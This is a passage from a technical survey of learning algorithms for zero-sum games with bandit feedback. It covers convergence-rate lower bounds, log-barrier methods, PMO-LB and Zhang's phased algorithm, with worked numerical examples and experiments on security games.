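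Most of the exploration comes from the entropy bonus. The forced exploration floor of $1/(nt^2)$ makes the learner play any given row fewer than two extra times over the whole game, and is there to keep the logarithms of the probabilities bounded. The term $\beta_t$ limits how large an estimate can get, but makes estimates too small on average. Players who only want a bound on the expected gap can choose different parameters and reach $t^{-1/6}$.

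### Playing the average

A player who knows that its average strategy is good could play that average, but its learning algorithm would then receive the wrong feedback. In each round, the algorithm proposes a strategy and needs feedback on how each action would do against the strategy the opponent's algorithm proposes, but both players are playing averages of all their proposals so far.

In 2025 Cai and colleagues noticed that a player can undo the averaging, since payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy. Let $\bar u_t$ be the payoff vector against the opponent's average after $t$ proposals. The payoff vector against its latest proposal is

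$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - \sum_{k<t} u_k .$$

Suppose the attacker's algorithm proposes attacking server 1 with probability 0.5 in round 1 and 0.3 in round 2. The attacker plays 0.5 in round 1 and the average of the two proposals, 0.4, in round 2. The defender sees the payoff vectors $(0.333, 0.167)$ and $(0.267, 0.200)$. Doubling the second vector and subtracting the first gives $(0.200, 0.233)$, which is what the two rows would earn against the round 2 proposal of 0.3.

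Any algorithm whose average play converges can be converted into one whose current play converges at the same rate. With payoff-vector feedback, Cai and colleagues applied this conversion to optimistic Hedge and obtained a gap of order $(\log d)/T$ in every round $T$, where $d$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions. Earlier methods with a $1/T$ rate had bounds that grew like a power of $d$.

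With reward-only feedback, the players have to estimate $\bar u_t$. In batch $t$, each player keeps its average strategy fixed for about $d\,t^4$ rounds, mixed with a $1/t$ share of uniform play, and averages each action's rewards. Batches have to be this long because the formula multiplies the estimation error by $t$. Each action gets at least about $t^3$ samples in batch $t$, so its error is about $t^{-3/2}$, or $t^{-1/2}$ after the multiplication. The regret bound depends only on the squares of these errors, and their sum grows logarithmically. The gap in batch $t$ is then about $1/t$. Since $t$ batches take about $t^5$ rounds, the gap after $T$ rounds is about $T^{-1/5}$, with high probability. A cruder analysis that sums the errors themselves gives $T^{-1/7}$.

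The players still have to compute averages, which last-iterate convergence was supposed to make unnecessary. They also have to start and end their batches together, so both need to know the schedule.

### Why staying near equilibrium slows learning

Average play converges at the rate $t^{-1/2}$ under the same feedback, and until 2025 nobody knew whether current play could match it. Fiegel and colleagues proved that it can't, using the matrices

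$$A_\varepsilon = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 - \varepsilon & 1/3 + \varepsilon \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |\varepsilon| \le 1/12,$$

whose entries are the probabilities that the learner earns 1 instead of 0. The value is 1/2 for every $\varepsilon$, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy is always to play the columns equally often. The learner's equilibrium strategy does depend on $\varepsilon$. It plays row 1 with probability $1/(2-6\varepsilon)$, which is above 1/2 if $\varepsilon$ is positive and below 1/2 if it is negative. A learner on the wrong side of 1/2 guarantees at least $|\varepsilon|/2$ less than the value.

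So the learner has to find out the sign of $\varepsilon$, which it can do only if the opponent makes mistakes. If the opponent plays column 1 with probability $1/2 + \delta$, then on average row 1 earns $1/2 + \delta/3 - 2\delta\varepsilon$ and row 2 earns $1/2 - \delta/3$. At $\delta = 0$ both rows earn 1/2 whatever $\varepsilon$ is, so the rewards contain no information about $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.01$, row 1's average reward differs by 0.0004 between the games with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = -0.01$, and detecting this difference takes millions of plays. With $\delta = 1/2$, the difference is 0.02, and thousands of plays are enough.

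However, an opponent who strays by $\delta$ adds about $\delta/3$ to the duality gap, so a pair that guarantees a small gap in every round must keep $\delta$ small. Suppose the gap is at most about $t^{-a}$ in each round $t$. The learner's information about $\varepsilon$ after $T$ rounds is then at most of order $\varepsilon^2\sum_t \delta_t^2$, or about $\varepsilon^2 T^{1-2a}$. The learner can't tell the sign of $\varepsilon$ if $|\varepsilon|$ is smaller than $T^{-(1/2-a)}$, so in one of the games its gap in round $T$ is at least of that order. A gap of $T^{-a}$ is therefore possible only if $a \le 1/2 - a$, which means $a \le 1/4$.

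If the gap only has to be small in expectation, the opponent can play its equilibrium strategy exactly in most rounds and deviate by a large amount in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$. The expected gap is then of order $t^{-1/3}$, but the learner gets about $T^{2/3}$ very informative rounds, enough to detect an $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/3}$.

Later papers quote sometimes one exponent and sometimes the other, and both come from the same theorem. It says that for $0 < p \le 2$ no algorithm can keep

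$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Gap}(x_t,y_t)^p]\big)^{1/p}$$

below $\frac{4^{-1/p}}{118}\, t^{-1/(2+p)}$ in all these games, even if the promise applies only from some late round onwards. For $p = 1$ this is the expected gap, and the rate is $t^{-1/3}$. For $p = 2$ it is the root of the mean squared gap, and the rate is $t^{-1/4}$. The $t^{-1/4}$ limit carries over to guarantees that hold with high probability. If an algorithm's bound fails in round $t$ with probability at most $1/t$, the failures add at most $1/t$ to the mean squared gap, too little to matter. Hait and colleagues accordingly give $t^{-1/3}$ as the best rate in expectation and $t^{-1/4}$ as the best with high probability.

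The proof depends on how it formalises hidden actions. Both players' strategies may depend on the learner's actions and rewards, and on shared random numbers, but not on which columns the opponent played. This also restricts the opponent, which in reality knows its own actions. Fiegel and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable because the opponent already knows its equilibrium strategy and has nothing to learn. They also concede that "no communication" is hard to define completely, since a player could in principle pass on information through artificial choices of strategy.

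The theorem concerns the worst game for each $t$, and easier games allow faster rates. Hait and colleagues point out that Ito and colleagues' 2025 results for Tsallis-INF imply a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ when the game has a unique pure equilibrium, though the constant can be arbitrarily large.

### Algorithms that match the bound, with conditions

Fiegel and colleagues gave two algorithms in the same paper. In the simpler one, both players explore in a share $p_t$ of the rounds by running one step of a variant of Exp3. In all other rounds, they play the averages that this variant has produced so far. With $p_t = t^{-1/3}$, there are about $t^{2/3}$ exploration rounds by round $t$, so the averages have a gap of about $t^{-1/3}$. Exploration adds another $t^{-1/3}$ to the expected gap. With $p_t = t^{-1/2}$, the root of the mean squared gap is of order $t^{-1/4}$. Both rates match the lower bound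 up to logarithmic factors.

The players have to explore in the same rounds, since a learner who explores against an opponent's average strategy learns the wrong thing. They therefore share one random number $u$ between 0 and 1, drawn at the start, and explore whenever $u + p_1 + \dots + p_t$ passes a whole number. With $p_t = t^{-1/3}$, they explore about every tenth round around round 1,000. Sharing $u$ is a form of coordination. Exploration never stops, so a player can be very exploitable in infinitely many rounds, and no small bound holds for all rounds at once.

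Their other algorithm adds an entropy bonus of fixed strength $\tau$ to Exp3 and has no exploration rounds. After $t$ rounds, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most $2(n+m)/(\tau^2 t)$, so the strategies differ from that equilibrium by about $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$. The bonus adds a gap of order $\tau$. For a game of $T$ rounds, the best compromise is $\tau \approx T^{-1/4}$, which gives a final gap of order $T^{-1/4}$.

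Earlier in the game the guarantee is weaker, of order $T^{1/4}/t^{1/2}$. With $T = 10^8$, it is about 0.1 in round one million, where a $t^{-1/4}$ rate would give 0.03. Fiegel and colleagues tried shrinking $\tau$ during play but could not prove convergence, because the regularised equilibrium can move too slowly when a player's equilibrium strategy leaves out some actions. Instead, they alternated between an old copy of the algorithm and a new one with a longer horizon. This approach again requires a shared random number.

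### The log-barrier

A year later the same five researchers removed these conditions. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, replaced the entropy with the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. A learner who knew the expected rewards $g_i$ of its rows would choose $x$ to maximise

$$\sum_i x_i g_i + \tau \sum_i \log x_i .$$

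The second sum falls without limit as any probability approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. At the maximum, $x_i = \tau/(\lambda - g_i)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one of two rows earns 1 less than the other and $\tau = 0.1$. With the log-barrier, the learner plays the worse row with probability 0.09. With an entropy bonus of the same strength, that probability would be about 0.00005, so the learner would rarely notice if the row improved.

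The log-barrier also changes how a player responds to a surprising reward. Both players start from uniform strategies. In round $t$ the learner draws a row, receives $r$, sets the estimated loss $\hat\ell_i = (1-r)/x_{t,i}$ for that row and 0 for the others, and updates

$$\frac{1}{x_{t+1,i}} = \frac{1 - \eta_t\tau_t}{x_{t,i}} + \eta_t\hat\ell_i + \lambda_t ,$$

where $\lambda_t$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, let $\eta_t = \tau_t = 0.1$, and let a defender who guards each server half the time guard server 1 and catch nobody. The estimated loss is 2, and the probability of guarding server 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.475.

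If a row with probability 0.01 is drawn and gives a reward of 0, its estimated loss is 100. With $\eta_t = 0.01$, Exp3's exponential update would cut that row's probability by 63% before rescaling. In the log-barrier update above, $1/x_i$ rises from 100 to 101, so the probability falls by 1%. The relative change is never much more than $\eta_t$, however unlikely the row was. Because this limit holds on every draw, and not only on average as with entropy, the log-barrier allows a guarantee with high probability.

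The step sizes are of order $t^{-3/4}$ and the barrier's strength $\tau_t$ is of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to a logarithm. The 2023 proof followed a moving equilibrium, but this proof is based directly on how nearly the current strategies satisfy the conditions for a maximum. At the regularised equilibrium, $x_i(\lambda - g_i) = \tau_t$ for every row, and a similar equation holds for every column. The duality gap is the sum, over both players' actions, of each action's probability times its shortfall from the best action. If none of these products exceeds $2\tau_t$, the gap is at most $2(n+m)\tau_t$.

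The proof then bounds the squared deviation from these equations. In round $t$ the pull removes a fraction of about $1/t$ of it, and noise adds about $\eta_t^2 = t^{-3/2}$. These balance at $t^{-1/2}$, so the deviation itself is about $t^{-1/4}$, the same order as $\tau_t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$2(n+m)\,\tau\,\log\!\Big(\frac{t+T_0}{\delta}\Big)(t+T_0)^{-1/4}$$

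in every round, where $\tau$ and $T_0$ are constants that the players fix in advance. They share no random numbers and don't need to know how long the game will last.

The theorem requires a small step size and a much larger $\tau$, and the constants in its bound are large. With $\tau = 100$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound for a 2-by-2 game with payoffs between 0 and 1 drops below 1, the largest possible gap, only after about $2 \times 10^{18}$ rounds. Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that reasonable constants would work in practice, but report no experiments. They also leave open whether the log-barrier is necessary, or whether another regulariser could shrink during play in the same way.

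The table lists the convergence rates for matrix games with reward-only feedback and the number of rounds each rate implies for a gap of 0.1, with all constants set to 1 and logarithmic factors ignored.

| Result | Kind of guarantee | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | High probability | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100,000,000 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | Expected gap | $t^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 |
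| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | High probability | $t^{-1/5}$ | 100,000 |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | High probability | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025 | Expected gap, shared random number | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 |
| Average play of two Exp3-type players | High probability, average only | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 |

### Games with hidden information

In poker, a player makes several decisions in a row without seeing the other's cards. Fiegel and colleagues extended their algorithm to such games, provided that players never forget what they have seen and done. These games are harder because the expected payoff is no longer linear in the probabilities of individual moves. A player reaches its later decisions only if its earlier moves lead to them, so the probabilities are multiplied together. Game theorists therefore describe a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of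 a player's own moves, in which the payoff is linear. If a player bets with probability 0.5 and then calls a raise with probability 0.2, the sequence has probability 0.1.

The learner puts the log-barrier on the sequence probabilities and divides each observed loss by the probability of its own sequence up to that point. The rate is again $t^{-1/4}$, but $t$ now counts complete games, and $n+m$ becomes the total number of moves available across all the situations the players can distinguish. Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck, has 24 such moves, whereas each player has 64 pure strategies. However, every update changes the probabilities in the whole game tree, including the parts that play didn't reach. Whether players can update only the branch they visited is an open question.

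### Seeing the payoff of a mixture

Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, also reached a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability, but with different feedback. Their players choose points $x$ and $y$ from convex sets, such as ranges of prices or ways of splitting traffic between roads, and each sees the exact value of $x^\top A y$. In a matrix game, each player would see the expected payoff of its mixed strategy against the opponent's, without either drawing an action.

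They use the reduction that plays the running average, and recover the payoff vector by comparing the payoffs of two nearly identical strategies. Suppose the attacker goes to each server half the time, and the defender's average strategy, which guards server 1 with probability 1/3, earns 0.22222. If the defender plays its average strategy 99% of the time and guards server 1 the other 1%, it earns 0.22333. Subtracting 99% of 0.22222 from 0.22333 and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.333, the payoff of always guarding server 1, which the defender has learned while staying close to its average strategy.

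If actions were sampled, noise from the draws would hide the difference, and dividing by 0.01 would multiply that noise by 100. Here the only noise comes from the opponent's small shifts, which are of the same size as the learner's. Batches of about $t^3$ rounds are therefore enough, instead of $t^4$, and the rate improves from $t^{-1/5}$ to $t^{-1/4}$. Maiti and colleagues stress that the two kinds of feedback are not comparable, even when the convex sets are ordinary mixed strategies. Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound has the same exponent, but it applies to noisy rewards of sampled actions, so it doesn't show that $t^{-1/4}$ is the best possible rate here.

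### Games with states

In a game with states, the matrix game at each state depends on the values of later states, which change with the players' strategies. Cai and colleagues handled this in 2023 by running their regularised Exp3 at every state and updating the value estimates slowly. They assumed that whatever strategies the players use, the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most $L$. The gap then shrinks like $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ for any fixed $\nu > 0$.

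Without that assumption, players may never visit some states. For such games they proved a weaker result, that the average gap in the states the players visit shrinks at a rate of $t^{-1/10}$. This gap is calculated as if both players would play an equilibrium from the next step on.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) improved the rate under the first assumption to $t^{-1/4}$. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound for matrix games applies here too, and no algorithm can achieve a faster rate with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, players would need about 10,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.1, instead of more than a billion.

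Cai and colleagues used one set of value estimates both to average out noise and to define the matrix games, so the estimates had to change slowly, which slowed learning. Zhang uses two sets. The first is a moving average of observed results that updates quickly. The second defines the matrix games and moves towards the first by a small, capped amount, but only after every state has been visited at least once since the last change. Otherwise, the matrix game at a rarely visited state could change many times between visits.

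Within each state, the players use the log-barrier and weaken it more slowly when the two sets of estimates disagree. The cap on each change to the values has to shrink quickly as the barrier's strength $\tau$ falls, so reaching strength $\tau$ takes on the order of $\tau^{-4}$ changes. The gap is proportional to $\tau$, so it shrinks at the rate $t^{-1/4}$.

Players don't need to know $L$ or the length of the game, and the bound grows only like $(L+1)^{1/4}$, compared with $L^{2+1/\nu}$ before. If a player's opponent doesn't use the algorithm but settles on a fixed policy, the player will approach a best reply to that policy. The bound also contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-9/4}$, where $\gamma$ is the fraction of its present value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this factor is about 180, and since the gap shrinks only like $t^{-1/4}$, offsetting it takes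 about a billion times as many rounds.

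## 2024 to 2026: convergence of current play when actions are observed

Fiegel and colleagues proved that when players see only their own rewards, no algorithm can make the gap of current play shrink faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Their proof uses games in which the learner cannot determine a crucial number $\varepsilon$ in row 1 from its rewards as long as the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy.

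A learner that sees the opponent's actions can average the rewards in each column separately. After 10,000 rounds, half of them on row 1, it could estimate $\varepsilon$ to within about 0.007, even if the opponent never left its equilibrium strategy. The lower bound therefore doesn't apply to reward-and-action feedback. But the players still have to explore the matrix, and for last-iterate convergence they must do so without playing a bad strategy in any late round.

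### The one-player case

In a bandit problem, the duality gap is the amount by which the learner's choice falls short of the best arm. A learner with low regret may still occasionally play a terrible arm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out in later rounds by requiring that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in every round $t$ stays below a bound that shrinks as $t$ grows. One motivation is clinical trials, where later patients should get better treatments as evidence accumulates. The bound can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt t$, because the gaps would then add up to less than the regret that every bandit algorithm must incur in the worst case.

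UCB does not meet this standard. Its bonus for an arm is about $\sqrt{\log t/N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has played the arm. Since $\log t$ keeps growing, the bonus of an abandoned arm rises until the learner plays it again, and this happens infinitely often.

A variant called lil'UCB uses a bonus that depends on $N$ but not on $t$. It plays a bad arm only finitely often, but the last play comes very late. Suppose two arms pay fixed amounts that differ by $\Delta$. The learner stops playing the worse arm once that arm's bonus is below $\Delta$. Before the last play, the bonus exceeds $\Delta$ by an amount of order $\Delta^2$, so the learner plays the arm again only when the better arm's bonus has fallen below this excess. That takes at least order $1/\Delta^4$ rounds. The shortfall in that round is $\Delta$, while a $1/\sqrt t$ rate would allow only about $\Delta^2$.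 For $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner still plays the worse arm after more than 145,000 rounds.

Elimination avoids the problem. The learner plays all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm when its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Liu and colleagues prove that after $t$ rounds every surviving arm is within order $\sqrt{n/t}$ of the best, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of arms. In the example, the learner drops the worse arm by round 78,000 at the latest. Optimistic algorithms typically have lower regret than elimination in the early rounds, but fall behind later because they never stop exploring.

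Optimistic methods for two players have the same weakness. Hait and colleagues point out that such methods already kept the sum of the per-round duality gaps to order $\sqrt T$ when players see each other's actions, but this still allows rounds with a large gap, however late they occur.

### Why elimination fails with two players

In a game with a pure equilibrium, the players might try to eliminate pairs of actions with a large duality gap. Hait and colleagues show why this doesn't work with the matrix

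$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & \varepsilon \\ 0 & -\varepsilon & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small, positive and unknown. The only pure equilibrium is for both players to use action 1. If both use action 3, either could gain $\varepsilon$ by switching to action 2, so the gap is $2\varepsilon$. To find out how good this pair is, the players need to know $\varepsilon$, which appears only where one of them plays action 2 and the other plays action 3. Those pairs have a gap of $1+\varepsilon$, since a player who uses action 2 loses 1 to an opponent who switches to action 1.

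The players must keep playing these bad pairs to learn $\varepsilon$, but while they do, their current play stays far from equilibrium. This conflict doesn't arise in a bandit problem, because playing an arm gives information about that arm. Here, playing action 3 against action 3 shows only that the entry is 0.

A gentler approach never drops an action but plays it less often the worse it looks. FALCON, introduced by *Bypassing the Monster* (2020), does this for contextual bandits, where the learner sees relevant information before choosing an action. In the analysis of FALCON, the estimated and true shortfalls of each action are within about a factor of two of each other, apart from a small error that shrinks over time.

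An analogous statement about pairs of actions would require the players to know $2\varepsilon$ to within an error of order $1/\sqrt t$. That takes about $t$ observations of the bad pairs, each of which adds about 1 to the regret. Hait and colleagues credit this argument to Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), whose *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* uses the same matrix to show that such accurate estimates are incompatible with regret of order $\sqrt T$.

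Even knowing the gap exactly at every pair of actions would not be enough. In matching pennies, the gap is 2 at all four pairs of actions but 0 if both players toss fair coins.

The players could instead play a uniformly random action in a share $\alpha$ of the rounds and the equilibrium of their estimated matrix in the rest. Exploration then adds a gap proportional to $\alpha$, and estimation errors add one proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt t)$. These balance at $\alpha \approx t^{-1/4}$, which leads to a gap of order $\sqrt d\, t^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is each player's number of actions. Seeing the opponent's actions therefore does not make the gap shrink faster with $t$ unless the players also explore more cleverly.

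### A log-barrier on the estimated game

In May 2026 Hait and colleagues gave the first algorithm whose current play converges at the rate $t^{-1/2}$ with high probability in every game. They call it PMO-LB, for "phased minimax optimization with log-barrier regularization". It divides the game into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... rounds. At the start of each epoch, both players do the following:

1. They average the rewards observed for each entry of the matrix in the previous epoch, and use 0 for entries nobody hit. This gives the estimated matrix $\hat A$.
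2. They find the equilibrium $(x, y)$ of the game in which the learner maximises, and the opponent minimises,
$$x^\top \hat A y + \gamma \sum_i \log x_i - \gamma \sum_j \log y_j .$$
3. They play $x$ and $y$ for the whole epoch, each drawing its own actions.

The logarithms are the log-barrier from the previous section, which keeps every probability above zero. $\gamma$ shrinks like one over the square root of the epoch's length. The players solve only about $\log_2 t$ games in $t$ rounds. They don't communicate or share random numbers, since both have seen the same actions and rewards and can do the same calculation. Each therefore knows the other's current strategy if the other follows the algorithm. This does not count as uncoupled learning under Fiegel and colleagues' definition.

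In the 3-by-3 game with $\gamma = 0.01$, a small $\varepsilon$ and accurate estimates, both players use actions 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.015 and 0.33. The duality gap is about 0.03 and hardly depends on $\varepsilon$. Action 3 is safe because the other player uses action 1 so often that switching to action 2 would lose about 0.65. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of $\varepsilon$ would change that loss by only 0.03, so the players can play well without finding out how good it is for both to use action 3.

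### Why rarely played actions do no harm

The proof turns this observation into a general rule. At the equilibrium of the regularised game, the estimated amount that the learner could gain by switching to row $i$ is exactly

$$(\hat A y)_i - x^\top \hat A y = d\gamma - \frac{\gamma}{x_i},$$

and a similar equation holds for the opponent. For row 2 in the example, this is $0.03 - 0.68 = -0.65$. A row that the learner plays rarely is one that looks much worse than the rest.

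Such a row is also poorly estimated. In an epoch of $\ell$ rounds, the players hit entry $(i,j)$ about $\ell x_i y_j$ times, so the estimate of that entry is off by about $1/\sqrt{\ell x_i y_j}$. Weighted by the opponent's strategy, these errors add up to at most about $\sqrt{d/(\ell x_i)}$ for the whole row. As $x_i$ falls, this error grows like $1/\sqrt{x_i}$, but the margin by which the row looks worse grows faster, like $\gamma/x_i$. The error can therefore exceed the margin by at most $d/(4\gamma\ell)$. With $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt\ell$ and $d$ fixed, this excess is of order $1/\sqrt\ell$, so no row can be much better than it looks.

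This calculation assumes that the observations come from the players' current strategies, but they come from the previous epoch's strategies. If an action's probability rose from almost zero to a large value between epochs, the players would rely on entries they had hardly seen. Hait and colleagues prove that with high probability no action's probability grows by more than a factor of $16d$ from one epoch to the next. Each player's strategy changes partly because the other's does, but in a zero-sum game these effects cancel when the two players' changes are added. The rest of the change comes from new estimates and the smaller $\gamma$, and the log-barrier limits how much either can move a small probability.

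The factor $16d$ is generous, since it would allow an action's probability to jump from 0.001 to 0.16 in a 10-action game. To allow for such jumps, the proof needs a larger $\gamma$, and the resulting gap is of order

$$d^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(d \log t/\delta)}{t}}$$

in every round $t$ at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Hait and colleagues suspect that the factor $d^2$ is too large. The constants in the proof are also large. For a 2-by-2 game with payoffs between −1 and 1, where the gap is never more than 2, the bound at 95% confidence falls below 2 only after about 4 million rounds.

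### Experiments on security games

Hait and colleagues tested PMO-LB on two security games from GUARD, a 2025 benchmark for game-solving algorithms. Each game models one mobile defender and several stationary attackers on a 7-by-7 map. The games' payoff matrices are 61 by 21 and 39 by 35. The researchers averaged each algorithm's results over ten runs of ten million rounds.

PMO-LB was compared with five other algorithms in two games. Four of these don't use the opponent's actions: Cai and colleagues' algorithms from 2023 and 2025, which have rates of $t^{-1/8}$ and $t^{-1/5}$, and one each from Fiegel and colleagues' 2025 and 2026 papers. The fifth is the method that mixes the estimated equilibrium with uniform exploration. PMO-LB had the smallest duality gap throughout in both games. For most of the algorithms, the convergence rate fitted on logarithmic axes from round 10,000 onwards agreed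 with the theory. Between round 10,000 and round ten million, a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ would shrink the gap about 32-fold, while $t^{-1/4}$ would shrink it only 5.6-fold.

The comparison with the exploration method is the fairest, since it is the only other algorithm that uses the same information. In these games, ten million rounds give more than 7,000 observations per entry on average, so the test doesn't show how PMO-LB performs when data are scarce.

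The results also depend on the parameter settings. The researchers used the theoretical values where available and otherwise tuned the algorithms for stable performance. With 61 actions, the theoretical value of $\gamma$ would still be about 8 in the last epoch. For payoffs between −1 and 1, a barrier that strong would keep both players' strategies almost uniform for the entire run, so PMO-LB probably did well with a much smaller $\gamma$ than the theorem requires.

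### One pair of strategies to learn and another to play

In September 2026 Zhang reduced the gap to order $\sqrt{d/t}$, up to logarithmic factors, with an algorithm that never estimates the payoff matrix. Like the 2025 method of Cai and colleagues, it has the players play averages of the strategies their learning algorithms propose. In the 2025 method, the players needed a long batch of rounds to estimate how well each action would do against the opponent's latest proposal.

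If players see each other's actions, they can get this information from a single round by reweighting the reward. The algorithm learns using an auxiliary pair of strategies $(u, v)$, while the players draw their actions from a played pair $(x, y)$. Suppose the attacker goes to server 1 with probability 0.4 under $y$ and 0.2 under $v$. When the defender sees an attack on server 1, it halves its reward, because the attacker would go there half as often under $v$. It then divides by the probability of its own action, as in Exp3. Apart from a small correction that keeps the estimates from getting too large, the defender's estimate is correct on average for play against $v$, although the attacker played $y$.

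The estimates are very noisy when the auxiliary strategies are far from the played ones, and two features of the algorithm control this noise.

**Adaptive weights.** After each round, the players mix the auxiliary strategies into the played ones with weight

$$a_t = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{d}{\sum_i u_{t,i}/x_{t,i} + \sum_j v_{t,j}/y_{t,j}}\right\},$$

and they scale the learning step by the same factor. If the two pairs are equal, $a_t$ is 1/2. If the learner plays its two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while its auxiliary strategy has them the other way round, $a_t$ drops to 0.18, even if the opponent's two strategies agree.

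**Ratio correction.** The auxiliary strategies follow multiplicative weights, but with an extra factor. With $\hat\ell_t$ as the vector of estimated losses and $\eta$ as the step size,

$$u_{t+1,i} \;\propto\; u_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta a_t \hat\ell_{t,i}}\, \frac{x_{t,i}}{x_{t+1,i}} .$$

The last factor is smallest for the actions whose played probability is rising fastest, which are those to which $u$ gives much more probability than $x$ does. The factor therefore slows the auxiliary strategy when that strategy gets too far ahead of the played one. In the proof, it lowers the regret bound by an amount that grows with the mismatch between $u$ and $x$. The adaptive weights keep the noise's contribution to the bound in proportion to the same mismatch, so for a small enough $\eta$ the reduction outweighs the noise. The correction itself adds little to the bound, because its logarithms cancel from one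 round to the next, leaving only those of the first and last probabilities.

The algorithm works in phases. Each phase starts from a baseline pair whose gap is at most some number $e$, beginning with uniform strategies and $e = 2$. The players give the baseline a large initial weight $\tau_0$, of order $d/e^2$ up to logarithms, and mix in the auxiliary strategies until the total weight reaches $4\tau_0$. If the auxiliary strategies have contributed weight $W$ so far, then with high probability the gap of the played pair is at most

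$$\frac{5e}{4}\cdot\frac{\tau_0}{\tau_0 + W} .$$

Early in the phase, the auxiliary strategies may be poor, but they have little weight, and the gap never exceeds $5e/4$. At the end, $W$ is at least $3\tau_0$ and the gap is at most $5e/16$. The final pair of strategies becomes the next baseline, and the players halve $e$. They don't need to measure the gap, which they couldn't do without knowing the matrix. A phase with half the target gap takes about four times as long, so the gap falls like $1/\sqrt t$.

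No algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. If all the columns of the matrix are identical, seeing the opponent's actions doesn't help, and the learner faces a bandit problem with $d$ arms. Finding an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes at least order $d/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order $\sqrt{d/t}$ in every game. In self-play, seeing the opponent's actions removes the slowdown, so current play can converge as fast in $t$ as average play does.

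### What the number of actions costs

The table shows how many rounds each guarantee requires for a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. It includes Cai and colleagues' 2025 algorithm for hidden actions, whose gap is of order $(d/t)^{1/5}$.

| Actions per player | Entries in the matrix | Cai and colleagues (actions hidden) | PMO-LB | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
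| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 10,000 |

Going from 10 to 100 actions multiplies the number of rounds by 10,000 for PMO-LB and by 10 for Zhang's algorithm. PMO-LB has a better guarantee than the hidden-action algorithm only for gaps smaller than $1/d$. But PMO-LB beat that algorithm in both experiments, which suggests that the factor $d^2$ comes mostly from looseness in the proof.

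If each player has 1,000 actions, Zhang's rate would give a gap of 0.1 after about 100,000 rounds, a tenth of the number of entries in the payoff matrix. A method that needs to observe every entry can't be that fast. The algorithm also needs little computation, since each round takes a number of operations proportional to $d$, whereas PMO-LB stores a $d$-by-$d$ matrix and solves a game at the start of each epoch.

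The constants are large. At 95% confidence, the formula for $\tau_0$ makes the first phase last at least 4.8 million rounds in a 2-by-2 game and about a billion with 100 actions. Early in that phase the guarantee is trivial, because the gap can never exceed 2, and by the end it only limits the gap to at most 0.625. Zhang reports no experiments, so it is unclear whether the algorithm works with much smaller constants, as PMO-LB seems to.

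### Opponents who don't follow the algorithm

Both theorems assume that each player runs the prescribed algorithm, whereas the regret bounds in an earlier section hold against any opponent. Without this assumption, a hostile opponent can exploit PMO-LB indefinitely. For example, an attacker in the server game could attack only server 1 in one epoch, only server 2 in the next, and so on. After an epoch of attacks on server 1, the defender has no data on server 2 and assumes that the payoffs there are 0. Once $\gamma$ is small, the equilibrium of its regularised game is to guard server 1 about two thirds of the time. The attacker then switches to server 2, and the defender earns 1/9 per round, half the value of the game. When the attacker returns to server 1, the defender guards it a third of the time and earns just the value, 2/9. Its Nash regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$. Keeping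 the data from earlier epochs would stop this attacker, but the theorem would still not cover opponents who deviate.

In Zhang's algorithm, the learner uses the opponent's prescribed probabilities to reweight its rewards. If the opponent draws its actions from a different distribution, the resulting estimates are wrong on average, however long the learner plays.

### When the algorithm picks both actions

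The assumption that both actions are observed holds automatically when one program chooses them. In the dueling bandits problem, a learner repeatedly shows someone two items, such as search results, and observes which one the person prefers. The payoff for the pair $(i,j)$ is the probability that item $i$ wins minus the probability that $j$ wins. Swapping the items changes the sign, so the value of the game is 0. In the 3-by-3 matrix above, for example, item 1 always beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3 slightly more than half the time, and items 1 and 3 each win half the time against each other. Hait and colleagues consider preference learning a natural application of their result because the program knows which pair it showed.

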